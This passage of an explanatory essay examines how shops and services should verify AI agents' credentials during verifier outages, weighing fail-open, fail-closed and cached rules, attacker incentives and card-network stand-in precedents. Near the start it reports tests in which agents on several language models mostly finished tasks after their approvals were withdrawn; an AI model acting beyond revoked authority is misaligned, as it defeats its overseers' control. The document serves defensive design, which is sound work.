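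The relying service can report the remaining time and number of actions in each reply. It can also keep accepting some requests after the limit is reached. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* always allows reversible actions and requires a current lease only for irreversible ones. A shop could let an agent that has reached its limit view its own orders and cancel those it placed in the same session.

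The service shouldn't rely on the agent to stop itself. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes tests in which approvals were withdrawn while agents built on five language models were working. Timely notice prevented nearly all unauthorised actions by three of the models and a smaller share by the other two. Without notice, agents on all five models mostly finished their tasks anyway, even when they could have looked up the change. During an outage, the agent gets no notice of a revocation, so the service has to enforce the limit where the action takes effect.

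*The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) studied agents whose protection service gave incomplete answers. Blocking alone prevented unsafe actions but left tasks unfinished, and adding trusted guidance on how to proceed helped some models finish safely. A refusal during an outage should therefore include the reason and when to try again.

Work that the agent has handed to others can continue after the agent stops. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* describes how a message already in a queue can lead a remote worker to turn a reservation into a purchase, even after a controller has confirmed a cancellation, revoked the token and seen the agent's process end. In the paper's tests, cancellation alone did not stop such late actions, but a barrier at the service that carried them out did. A shop that checks an agent when an order enters the queue should check again before shipping the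 goods.

Software for building agents supports these measures unevenly. *Airlock* (2026) reports that A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, attempts to cancel a task but doesn't guarantee success. AutoGen can save and reload an agent's state. CrewAI has time limits but no command to stop a run, and its replay function repeats every later task, which could include a payment.

In the supercomputer runtime, a supervisor checks the lease every 100 milliseconds, freezes the program itself when the lease runs out and unfreezes it after a renewal. A program can also check whether it still has permission before it starts to write a file, so that the supervisor doesn't freeze it partway through. The supervisor has to stop everything the program has started. In an early version, 15 simulation processes kept running after their supervisors had died.

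When the verifier is reachable again, the agent needs a new check before it continues. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a paused program can resume after its lease has expired and continue as if the lease were still valid. The service can prevent this by numbering each authorisation and rejecting any request with an old number. In *HearthNet*, an agent that returns with an expired lease must load the current state and request new authorisation before acting.

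The saved state should include the finished steps and the keys of any steps whose outcome is uncertain. The count of used actions should be kept in a separate record that a restart can't roll back. Otherwise, an agent could recover its whole action budget by returning to an earlier save.

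## How the rule changes what an attacker gains from an outage

The earlier comparison of losses assumed that outages are accidental, so their timing is unrelated to who is requesting access. An attacker who can cause an outage chooses when it happens, so the requests that arrive during it may be much worse than usual. Whether the service fails open or closed determines who would want to cause an outage.

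### Intruders and saboteurs

If a service fails open, an outage helps anyone who holds a revoked or false credential, because the service admits that person's agent until the outage ends.

Web browsers that go ahead when a certificate check gets no answer are a precedent for fail-open rules. ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a blog post by Google's Adam Langley, compares these checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". To misuse a revoked certificate, an attacker has to intercept the victim's connection to the site, and someone who can do that can usually block the check too. Chrome therefore planned to drop most online checks and send users a list of revoked certificates instead. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, reports that Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer of web certificates, has since switched off its online status service,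 mainly to protect privacy. According to Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025), Firefox now stores a compressed list of all publicly logged revocations and updates it every 12 hours, while Chrome's list covers about 1% of revocations. APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, reports in *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026) that many programs that still check online go ahead without an answer.

The browser precedent applies only partly to agents. A false website has to get between the browser and the real site, but a false agent can send its request to a shop from anywhere. To block the shop's check, the false agent's owner needs another ability, such as control of the shop's connection. In ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), Langley makes a similar point about signed programs that arrive by email. A fail-open check is still useful there because an attacker has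 to do much more than send an email to defeat it. A fail-open check on agents likewise stops thieves who can't cause an outage.

Some intruders can cause an outage. CISA's *Russian State-Sponsored Cyber Actors Gain Network Access by Exploiting Default Multifactor Authentication* (2022), a joint warning by the US cybersecurity agency and the FBI, describes intruders who cut one organisation off from the service that confirmed its staff's logins. The login check failed open by default. The case involved people's logins, not agents'. Google, Cloudflare and Microsoft traced the outages described earlier to their own mistakes or to a supplier, so they aren't evidence that anyone has attacked an agent's verifier to exploit a fail-open rule.

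If a service fails closed, an intruder has no reason to cause an outage, but people who want agents stopped do. A saboteur can halt a company's work, a competitor can divert its customers, and an extortionist can demand money to let the agents run again. Sharma, whose design halts every agent that can't renew its attestation, warns of this risk.

Langley argued that browsers could not all refuse unanswered checks, partly because an attack on one status server would then take down many websites. Attackers would turn to those servers, and it was unclear whether certificate issuers could afford to defend them. Browsers generally didn't adopt that rule, so the prediction remains untested. The cost of running a busy verifier is easier to document. At its peak in 2025, Let's Encrypt's status service handled more than 140,000 requests a second, and Aas thanks the network company Akamai for donating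 the delivery network that carried them. A new agent registry may not have a donor to cover that cost.

### An outage that has to outlast the window

Failing stale reduces the gain for both kinds of attacker. If the shop described earlier has a cache lifetime of 10 minutes and a grace period of 20, and rechecks each agent as soon as its stored verdict expires, each verdict stays usable for another 20 to 30 minutes after an outage begins. An outage shorter than 20 minutes then stops none of the agents the shop knows, and a one-hour outage stops each of them for 30 to 40 minutes. The shop has no stored verdict for an unfamiliar agent, so it turns that agent away from the start.

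An outage extends a thief's access by at most the grace period. Suppose the operator revokes a stolen credential two minutes after the shop last checked it. With a working connection, the shop would learn of the revocation at its next check, eight minutes later. If an attacker has cut the connection by then, the shop admits the thief for another 20 minutes and then refuses, even if the outage continues. Cutting the connection after that check doesn't help the thief, because the shop has already stored the revocation.

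| Rule | Gain for someone with a bad credential | Gain for someone who wants agents stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Fail open | Access for the whole outage | None |
| Fail closed | None | Every agent stops at its next check |
| Fail stale, then refuse | A revoked credential works up to 20 minutes longer; an unfamiliar one doesn't work | Unfamiliar agents stop at once, known ones after 20 to 30 minutes |

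Each minute added to the grace period cuts a minute from the downtime a saboteur can cause, but it also gives a thief another minute to act without verification. Operators should therefore choose a longer grace period if they are more worried about sabotage than theft.

Pushed revocations also make an intruder's task harder. Langley pointed out in the 2012 ImperialViolet post that an attacker has to block updates to Chrome's list constantly from the moment of revocation. With an on-demand check, the attacker only has to block the check during the attack. This protection is weaker without the regular signed messages and age limits described earlier.

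### How far the outage reaches

If the verifier is down for everyone, every service that fails closed turns agents away once its stored verification results expire. Such an outage suits an extortionist, who can demand money from the verifier's owner, and a saboteur who wants wide disruption. It is much less useful to a competitor that relies on the same verifier and would lose its own agent customers too. A thief could use a stolen credential at every service that fails open, but an outage this wide soon attracts attention.

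If an attacker cuts off a single shop, the verifier keeps working for everybody else. A competitor benefits if the shop fails closed, because the agents it refuses can buy elsewhere. If the shop fails open, a thief benefits and may have longer before anyone notices. The intruders in the CISA case caused an outage of this kind. A registry could watch for services that normally query it every few minutes and suddenly stop, but it would need another way to warn the shop's staff.

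An attacker may also want to stop one company's agents at every shop, and can do so by disabling the company's key directory. If a shop keeps its copy of the directory for up to 24 hours and refreshes it every 12, the outage has to last at least 12 hours to affect that shop. With the lifetime that Singh proposes, five minutes is enough. A short lifetime therefore makes sabotage much easier.

Some outages disable only part of a check. A service may keep a record of the signatures it has accepted so that it can reject copies. Meunier and Major write that if this record is unavailable, a valid signature is no evidence that it hasn't been reused. Someone who has copied a signed request therefore gains from the outage, as someone with a spent Turnstile token could have. An agent can reduce that gain by signing each request's method and path as well as the shop's domain name, so that nobody can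 turn a copied request to view a page into a request to buy something.

### Directories that the agent's operator controls

In Web Bot Auth, the agent's request includes the address of the key directory. The agent's operator usually runs that directory, so it can make the fetch fail without attacking anyone or disturbing other services. If a shop admits agents whenever the fetch fails, the operator can decide whether its agent is checked.

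If a failed fetch gets an agent admitted, bad operators will make sure that their directories never answer, so a failed fetch may be strong evidence that an agent is bad. Suppose 1% of unfamiliar agents are bad, and an honest agent's directory fails to answer 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. Among 100,000 unfamiliar agents, fetches would fail for all 1,000 bad ones and 495 of the 99,000 honest ones. About two thirds of the agents that the shop admits this way would be bad.

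Meunier and Major state that a failed fetch is not evidence about the signer. That is true only if an agent gains no advantage when the fetch fails, which their draft tries to ensure. Until a shop has fetched the directory and found a key that verifies the request, the URL is only a claim, and the shop must not apply any policy to it. The draft also advises that a request should stay in the shop's existing process for handling bots if the shop can't verify its signature. A bad agent then gains nothing by making its directory fail. If the shop lets any visitor browse but only verified agents buy, the agent can look at the catalogue, which it could have done without a signature.

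The shop shouldn't go further and treat a request with an unverifiable signature as worse than an unsigned one. If it did, an honest agent whose directory was down would do better to leave its requests unsigned, and the shop would lose its only clue to who sent them.

Stored directories remove most of the problem for operators the shop already knows. If a fetch fails, the shop keeps its stored copy, so an impostor who gives a well-known operator's URL can't produce a matching signature. A thief who has the operator's private key gains if the directory fails just before the operator removes the public key. But the thief would have to disrupt someone else's directory, and the gain ends when the shop's copy expires.

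A site that accepts only directories listed in advance, as ModPageSpeed's tool does, avoids the problem but can't verify newcomers.

### When some outages are deliberate

The earlier shop, which earned $1 on an order and lost $1,000 to a bad agent, had a threshold of about 0.1% for admitting agents that it can't check. Suppose that 0.05% of requests are bad in an accidental outage and 5% in a deliberate one, that one outage in ten is deliberate, and that the shop can't tell which kind it is facing. The chance that a request is bad is then

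0.9 × 0.05% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.545%.

This is more than five times the threshold, so the better rule changes from admitting requests to refusing them. If all outages were accidents, admitting would cost the shop $0.50 a request on average and refusing would cost about $1.00. When one outage in ten is deliberate, admitting costs $5.45 and refusing costs about $0.99. More than 90% of the loss from admitting comes from the deliberate outages.

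The calculation assumes the same number of requests during every outage. If deliberate outages brought twice as many, the share of bad requests would rise to about 0.95%. An outage counts as deliberate here only if the people who caused it hold bad credentials and use them. If someone causes an outage only to disrupt service, the mix of requests doesn't change, so the outage counts as accidental.

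The rates are invented. In ENISA's figures for trust service providers, about one incident in seven was malicious, but such an attack need not involve false credentials. The share of bad requests passes the threshold once about one outage in a hundred is deliberate, so the exact figure matters less than it might seem.

The number of deliberate outages also depends on the rule. If the shop refuses agents during outages, intruders have no reason to cause any, and its records will show only accidental ones. Applied to those records, the formula favors admitting agents, but doing so would give intruders a reason to cause outages again. The shop should therefore compare the rules using the outages it would expect under each.

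If each outage brings 1,000 requests, a shop that fails open loses about $54,500 over ten outages, one of them deliberate. If it fails closed, the deliberate outage doesn't happen and the nine accidents cost about $9,000 in lost profit. Saboteurs would have to cause about 45 more outages before failing closed cost as much as failing open. Failing open could easily be cheaper for a service that loses less from a bad agent or more from a refusal.

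### Defences

A second route to the verifier, for example over another network, makes an outage harder for both intruders and saboteurs to cause, because they must block both routes. It gives little protection against someone who controls the service's connection, since both routes may pass through it, and none against an operator who takes down its own directory. Routes that look separate can also depend on the same supplier. Sharma recommends redundant routes to the authority that confirms attestations but concedes that they "mitigate but do not eliminate" the risk.

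An attacker can also target an emergency channel. In Sharma's design, sending false emergency signals could keep the machines constantly renewing their attestations, and blocking real ones would keep an old policy in force. The design therefore accepts only signed signals, and at most one in each half of a policy period, or one every 30 seconds in the healthcare example.

With stapling, the agent itself delivers a recent signed statement of its status, so an attacker gains nothing by cutting one shop off from the verifier. After a revocation, a thief can reuse an old statement only until it expires.

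This works only if the shop requires a statement, because a thief would otherwise leave it out. *Portable Revocation Statements for Action-Bound Authorization Artifacts* (Schrock, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, sets out the corresponding rule for agents' permissions. A service must not treat a missing or outdated status as proof that a permission is still valid, but a revocation never expires.

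Under the same draft, the service accepts a revocation only if its signature matches a key that the service has stored in advance. Without this rule, a saboteur could stop good agents by forging revocations, without needing an outage.

The statement also has to expire quickly. In the 2014 ImperialViolet post, Langley noted that someone who hijacked a website could attach a status reply from before the revocation, and that such replies generally stayed valid for days. A 2022 Let's Encrypt reply, reprinted by APNIC, was valid for seven days. But if statements expired after ten minutes, every honest agent would need a new one from the verifier every ten minutes, so a saboteur who took the verifier down for everyone would stop all of them within that time.

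Short-lived credentials involve the same compromise, since an issuer can withdraw one by not renewing it. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, announced optional web certificates that last 160 hours. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* states that the vast majority of its certificates last 90 days. If a website renews a 160-hour certificate halfway through its life, a saboteur has to keep the issuer down for 80 hours before the certificate lapses, while a thief may be able to use a stolen one for up to 160 hours. APNIC doubts that cutting lifetimes from 90 days to 45 improves security much, because attackers now do their damage in minutes. That objection is stronger for agents that act within seconds.

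A service can also set an alarm for unusual failures, such as a fault that affects it but not its neighbours, or a sudden rise in requests it can't verify. It could then admit agents unless the alarm sounds. Suppose the alarm sounds in 90% of deliberate outages and 10% of accidental ones. With the rates in the example, about 1.2% of outages without an alarm are still deliberate. Across all outages without an alarm, about 0.11% of requests are bad, which is just above the threshold, so the shop should refuse agents even when the alarm is silent. If the alarm caught 95% of deliberate outages, the share of bad requests would fall to about 0.08%, and the shop could admit agents when the alarm is silent.

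The alarm discourages intruders, but a saboteur may be able to set it off on purpose to make the shop refuse everyone. It also can't detect an operator that disables only its own directory, because one more failed fetch hardly changes the overall failure rate.

A cap on unverified admissions limits an intruder's total gain. If the shop admits at most 20 unchecked agents during an outage, and each can take goods worth $1,000, the intruder gains at most $20,000. Causing an outage to steal goods isn't worthwhile if it costs more than that. The cap doesn't improve the shop's expected result on each admission, though. At a bad share of 0.545%, the shop loses an average of $109 to fraud on the 20 admissions and saves only about $20 in profit.

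False agents could also fill all 20 places and leave none for honest ones. The shop could guard against this by reserving most of the places for agents whose signatures it has verified before and can still check with a stored key. A separate cap for each URL would help little. Under the Web Bot Auth draft, query text at the end of a URL is ignored so that an operator can't turn one key file into many identities, but the operator can still set up new URLs.

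## Setting the rule by what the agent wants to do, and who sets it

A cap on unchecked admissions counts a request to read the returns policy the same as a request for a gift card, although wrongly admitting the gift card request costs far more. A shop can instead base its rule on the action the agent requests.

The threshold for admitting an agent, G / (L + G), varies so much with what the agent wants to do that no single rule suits all three requests below. If refusing an agent a public page costs the shop 10 cents in lost business, and admitting a bad agent costs 1 cent in bandwidth, the shop should admit the agent unless the credential is more than about 91% likely to be bad. For the ordinary order, with $1 of profit against $1,000 of stolen goods, the threshold is 0.1%. For gift-card codes, which a thief can resell within minutes, the harm might be $5,000, which lowers the threshold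 to 0.02% at the same profit.

### Tiers of risk in a payment protocol

The ChainIT payment protocol limits the age of a stored status record and sorts payments into three tiers. Blackburn and colleagues put small, reversible payments to known payees in the low tier, where the service may rely on a signed status record up to the longest age the organisation allows. Normal supplier payments fall in the standard tier, where the age limit is shorter and the service makes a live query if the evidence has changed or the record is close to its limit. The high tier covers new payees, changed bank details, large or cross-border sums and irreversible payments. These always need a live query, and some need further approval.

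So during an outage, a low-risk payment can go through on a stored answer, a standard payment needs a more recent one, and a high-risk payment stops. No tier allows a payment without an answer.

If the stored information is too old, the outcome is "Stale / Unknown", which is separate from a rejection. The organisation then holds the payment, sends it for review or denies it, depending on the risk. Holding is often best, because the payment can go through after the outage without the agent starting again.

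The protocol also separates preparing a payment from making it. An agent gets a session credential that lasts minutes to hours and lets it gather evidence and propose payments. To make a payment, it needs a second credential that is tied to that exact payment, works once and lasts seconds to minutes. The payment system must not accept the session credential as authorization to pay. In an outage, an agent can therefore keep comparing invoices until its session ends, while the payments wait for whatever check their tier requires.

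The tiers come with no limits in minutes, so an organisation that adopts them still has to choose the numbers. Blackburn and colleagues illustrate the design with an invented company and report no measured results. Their work is evidence that graded rules can be written precisely, but not yet that they reduce losses.

### How Visa marks browsing and paying

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets shops recognise AI agents that Visa has approved. Visa vets each agent and then gives it its own signing key, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. Visa built the protocol on the same standard for signed web requests as Web Bot Auth. Each signature carries a tag, either "agent-browser-auth" for browsing or "agent-payer-auth" for an intended payment, according to *Visa Trusted Agent Protocol (TAP) Explained* by the payments company Eco.

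The agent's signature covers the tag, so an eavesdropper can't turn a copied browsing request into a purchase. In Visa's description of its *Trusted Agent Protocol*, the signature also covers a timestamp and a session identifier to prevent reuse. But a thief who has the agent's key can sign either tag, so a shop should judge a request's risk by the action itself and use the tag only as a consistency check. If a request tagged for browsing arrives at the checkout, the shop should refuse it.

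Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains how merchants can rebuild the signed text and verify it with the agent's public key. The guide has no instructions for when a merchant can't obtain the key, and it leaves the technical rules to a separate specification. A merchant working from the guide has to decide for itself what to do in that case.

The bank that issued the card also has to approve a card purchase. If the agent's key is unavailable and the bank is reachable, the bank's approval shows that the card is good, but not that the cardholder asked for this purchase.

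### When the bank doesn't answer

Card networks already have a rule for a verifier that doesn't respond. When a customer pays, the shop's bank sends a request through the network to the bank that issued the card, called the issuer. If the issuer doesn't reply in time, the network decides in its place, which is called stand-in processing.

Under Mastercard's *Transaction Processing Rules* (2025), issuers must use stand-in processing for all their Mastercard cards and generally may not set its limits below Mastercard's defaults, so they can't choose to fail closed. The issuer is liable for every payment that stand-in processing approves. The network still verifies the code that the card's chip generates, so a counterfeit chip card should fail even during an outage. Stand-in processing lacks only the issuer's current view of the account. Mastercard may also decline some or all stand-in requests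 for a group of cards if it detects fraud.

Issuers of US debit cards may set lower limits, but not below a minimum that rises with the length of the outage. For a standard debit card, the minimum is four payments and $50 on the first day, rising to six payments and $200 by the fourth day. For a business debit card, it rises from $750 to $1,000. Issuers must let through at least these amounts, which protects cardholders and shops from too many refusals.

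The rules already vary by payment type. An issuer's limit for a single in-person payment with a standard debit card must be at least $50 in most categories, but Mastercard sets no minimum for a single payment where the card is not present. An AI agent that shops online makes card-not-present payments, so a US debit issuer can give it a much tighter limit than a person in a shop.

Mastercard also penalises issuers that are unreachable too often. For cash machines and its Maestro debit cards, an issuer falls below standard if more than 2% of requests fail for two months in a row because it was down, faulty or slow. In the US, a single month is enough. The penalty starts at $15,000 and rises to $20,000 for a third offence. The issuer is best placed to prevent outages, and it has a reason to do so because it pays for transactions wrongly approved during them and may also pay a penalty if they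 are long.

An issuer can also be unreachable through no fault of its own. Marqeta's *STIPs on the Visa Network* (2025) reports that a change at Visa on 21 October 2025 stopped North American requests from reaching Marqeta, which processes card payments for issuers. Stand-in decisions and refusals rose until Visa reversed the change. Mastercard's rule makes the issuer liable for all stand-in approvals, which, as worded, would include those that followed a network fault.

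Figures from around 2020 in Visa's *Smarter STIP* show how cautious such rules can be. Issuers approved 93% of payments when they were available, but the fixed rules they had written for stand-in processing approved only 67%. Visa counted 101 million payments a year that arrived during outages. If the 26-point gap applied to all of them, the rules declined about 26 million payments a year that issuers would have approved. During an eight-hour outage at a Canadian processor in February 2019, stand-in processing declined all 600,000 payments.

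Since October 2020, Visa has offered issuers a machine-learning model instead of fixed rules. It learns from each card's history to predict what the issuer would have decided. It matches issuers' decisions more than 95% of the time, but a rule that approved everything would match them about 93% of the time. Visa says the model isn't a fraud detector and that most declines are over balances or limits. The model is therefore a good precedent for letting honest customers keep paying during an outage, but a poor one for catching a stolen credential.

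Other tools give the issuer more control. Marqeta's *Keeping transactions moving* describes a stand-in service that lets issuers decline all payments or approve them by amount, type of shop and frequency. With Mastercard's *Stand-In Authorization*, issuers can share a spending limit for each card in advance. An agent registry could similarly write an offline allowance into each credential.

The card-network precedent depends on two things that agent checks usually lack. A card network sees all of a card's payments and can add them up, but ten shops that each admit the same agent during an outage can't see one another's totals. Banks have also agreed to the network's rules on losses, whereas a shop and an agent's operator may never have dealt with each other before. Web Bot Auth does not settle who pays if the agent turns out to belong to a thief.

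### A table for one shop

The shop from the earlier examples can set its limits with the formula for the oldest usable answer, t < G / (L × m × h). As before, issuers revoke one credential in 10,000 each day (h), and a revoked credential turns up 100 times as often as a good one (m). The shop already holds the operators' keys and verifies every signature itself, so it only lacks information about which credentials have been revoked.

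The formula gave a limit of 2 hours 24 minutes for an order. The shop can still accept small orders when an answer is older than that. If it caps each agent at $100 in total, L falls to $100. A $20 order may earn only 25 cents, so the limit becomes 0.25 / (100 × 100 × 0.0001) = 0.25 days, or 6 hours.

A change of delivery address needs a shorter limit than an order, although it looks less serious. A thief who redirects a parcel might gain $200 in goods, but the shop can ask the customer to confirm the change, which costs it perhaps 10 cents in delay and annoyance. G is therefore 10 cents, and the limit is 72 minutes. In general, a shop has less reason to rely on an old answer when it has a better fallback.

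Gift cards attract thieves, so requests for them probably involve revoked credentials more often. If m is 1,000 and the harm is $5,000, the limit is under three minutes, so the shop might as well require a live check.

| Action | Oldest acceptable answer on a normal day | Grace period in an outage | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a public page | 24 hours | Until the outage ends | Limited access: the same pages, at the speed allowed to anonymous visitors |
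| Change a delivery address | 10 minutes | 1 hour | Human approval: hold the change until the customer confirms it |
| Place an order | 10 minutes | 2 hours | Spending cap: $20 an order and $100 an agent until the answer is 6 hours old, then refusal |
| Send a gift-card code | None: check every time | None | Refusal, with an invitation to try again when the registry is back |

The amounts and rates are invented, and a real shop should use its own. An unfamiliar agent has no stored answer, so it gets the fallback immediately. For orders, the fallback is refusal, because the spending cap also relies on an earlier answer.

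Asking the customer works better than asking the shop's staff, because at two minutes each, 1,000 held requests would take one employee more than 33 hours. The message has to reach the customer by a route that doesn't depend on the failed registry, and it should state the exact change, such as the new address. Blackburn and colleagues similarly require anyone who approves a payment to see its details and approve that exact payment. The approver must also have authority of their own to make the payment, because approval "cannot cure a lack of authority".

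### Who chooses

The shop knows what each action is worth but tends to count only its own losses, while the registry knows how often it revokes credentials but not whether the agent is trying to read a page or empty an account. ChainIT's formula combines the two views by applying the shorter of two age limits, one set by the risk tier and the other by the authority policy. A customer who is nervous about agents could similarly ask for a five-minute limit in the credential itself. This would protect the customer, who is the most likely to lose money if the shop lets a thief in.

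In practice, the software's default often sets the rule because nobody changes it. Four projects that issue or check credentials for AI agents handle missing revocation data differently. Legant lets a service either query revocation status live on every call or regularly download a signed list of revoked tokens. Ratify's *Revocation* and Clawdentity's *Revocation Model* also describe downloaded lists, and Ardur's *Revocation Model v0.1* uses the Token Status List format that Looker and colleagues are drafting.

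| Project | When revocation data is missing or too old | Timings |
|---|---|---|
| Legant, live query | Refuses | Query on every call |
| Legant, downloaded list | Admits until the token expires; refusal is optional | Sample code fetches the list every 10 seconds |
| Ratify | Uses the stored list up to a maximum age, then refuses | For API gateways, refresh after 60 seconds and refuse after 5 minutes |
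| Clawdentity | The operator picks admission or refusal | Refresh every 5 minutes |
| Ardur | Refuses, under a policy that each deployment selects | Credentials should last at most 1 hour, and delegated ones 5 minutes |

When the verifier is unreachable, Legant refuses or admits the agent depending on which method the developer picked, so a developer who keeps the default may not notice which rule applies. Admission is defensible if tokens last a few minutes, because a revoked token soon expires. But the issuer sets the token's lifetime, and if it raises that from five minutes to eight hours, every service that kept the default is exposed to a revoked token for up to eight hours without having changed anything.

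Ratify's limits vary by use. The longest, one hour, is for physical machines and offline work, probably because robots often lose their connection. But robots can also do irreversible damage, so a rule based on harm would set a much shorter limit for their riskier movements and let them keep only the ability to stop safely.

General-purpose tools have tended to refuse requests when a check is unavailable. Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines, can send each change to an outside service for approval before it takes effect. An early version let the change through by default if the service didn't respond, but the stable version refuses it. Envoy, a program that routes traffic between services, also refuses by default if its external authorisation check fails. In both, an administrator can reverse the default with one setting. In Kubernetes, refusing changes can also stop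 the approving service from restarting if it runs on the same machines that it guards.

Official guidance mostly lets each organisation set its own time limits. SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST, was not written for AI agents but covers several of the same problems. It includes a local cache of revocation data, a ban on using cached authenticators after a period the organisation chooses, and audited overrides of access controls. Leaving the period open is sensible for a catalogue that serves both hospitals and tax offices, but a small organisation may get little help from it in choosing one.

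A regulator could go further and, like Mastercard, set a minimum for what services must admit and decide who pays for mistakes. A fixed minimum would suit some services badly, since a bakery and a bank face different kinds of theft. Deciding who pays seems more useful, because a service that bears the loss has a reason to choose its own limits well.

### Where a graded rule can go wrong

A graded rule depends on grading each action correctly. If a shop classifies gift cards as ordinary orders, it will accept two-hour-old answers for them. Thieves look for actions whose risk the shop has underrated, so even if only 2% of its gift cards are misclassified, they will try to buy those. The shop can limit the damage by giving any unclassified action the strictest treatment, so that new features are refused during an outage until someone has assessed them. This will block new features more often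 than necessary.

Steps that seem harmless alone can also cause harm together. For example, an agent places an order while its credential is valid, and then a thief with the same credential changes the delivery address during an outage. The shop should therefore grade each action by the worst result it makes possible, and check again before shipping to an address changed during the outage.

Keeping a running total of spending catches a simpler version of the problem. In ChainIT's example, an invented company lets an agent spend $25,000 a month without asking anyone. When two payments of $4,000 arrive together and only $5,000 is left, the system reserves the money for one before it approves anything, so the other fails. Mastercard's stand-in limits also count both payments and dollars. A shop needs a limit for the whole outage as well as one for each agent, since a thief with 30 stolen credentials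 could otherwise take $3,000 under a cap of $100 per agent. These limits don't help if the steps take place at different shops, unless a shared party such as a card network keeps the total.

Agents may also move to the most lenient service. Suppose ten shops each get 1,000 requests during an outage, 0.5% of them bad, and nine of the shops refuse every request. All 45 bad agents from those nine shops move to the tenth, because thieves can use their revoked credentials only while the outage lasts. Perhaps a fifth of the 8,955 honest agents also move, and the rest wait. The tenth shop now has 50 bad requests among 2,836, or about 1.8%, more than three times the original 0.5%.

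If that shop bears its own losses, it will probably tighten its rule. If the losses fall on account holders, it gains nearly 1,800 extra customers, and its competitors face pressure to copy it. Publishing each service's rule would help honest operators plan for outages, but it would also show thieves which services to target. The card networks avoid much of this competition by applying one set of stand-in rules to all issuers. Agent services could do the same without agreeing on every number, if they agreed that a service that admits an unchecked agent pays for any losses the agent causes.

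Finally, people under pressure override the rule, which becomes a problem when the override outlasts the outage. A shop manager might see orders failing and tell staff to admit everyone, and then nobody turns the override off. If it stays on for a week after a 148-minute outage, it applies for about 69 times as long as the shop needed it.

If the shop's override switches off the check, the shop goes on admitting revoked agents even after the registry has recovered and could identify them. If the override only changes what happens when the check gives no answer, it has no effect while the registry works, but it stays in place as a fail-open rule that applies in the next outage, including one caused by an attacker.

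An override should expire automatically, for example after two hours, and need a second person to renew it. NIST's catalogue applies the same rule to emergency accounts, which a system should remove or disable automatically after a set period. An override should also cover only one row of the table at a time, so that a manager who wants orders to continue doesn't also release gift cards. ChainIT's records include any manual override of a payment's risk tier, with the policy version and the time, so that a reviewer can find it later.

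Staff also need a way to block a particular agent. In Clawdentity, a service can do this at its own gateway without waiting for the registry to revoke the agent. The block takes effect at once and works during an outage, but only at that service. It should not expire as readily as an emergency admission, because losing one customer's orders to a forgotten block is less serious than the theft a forgotten admission may allow.
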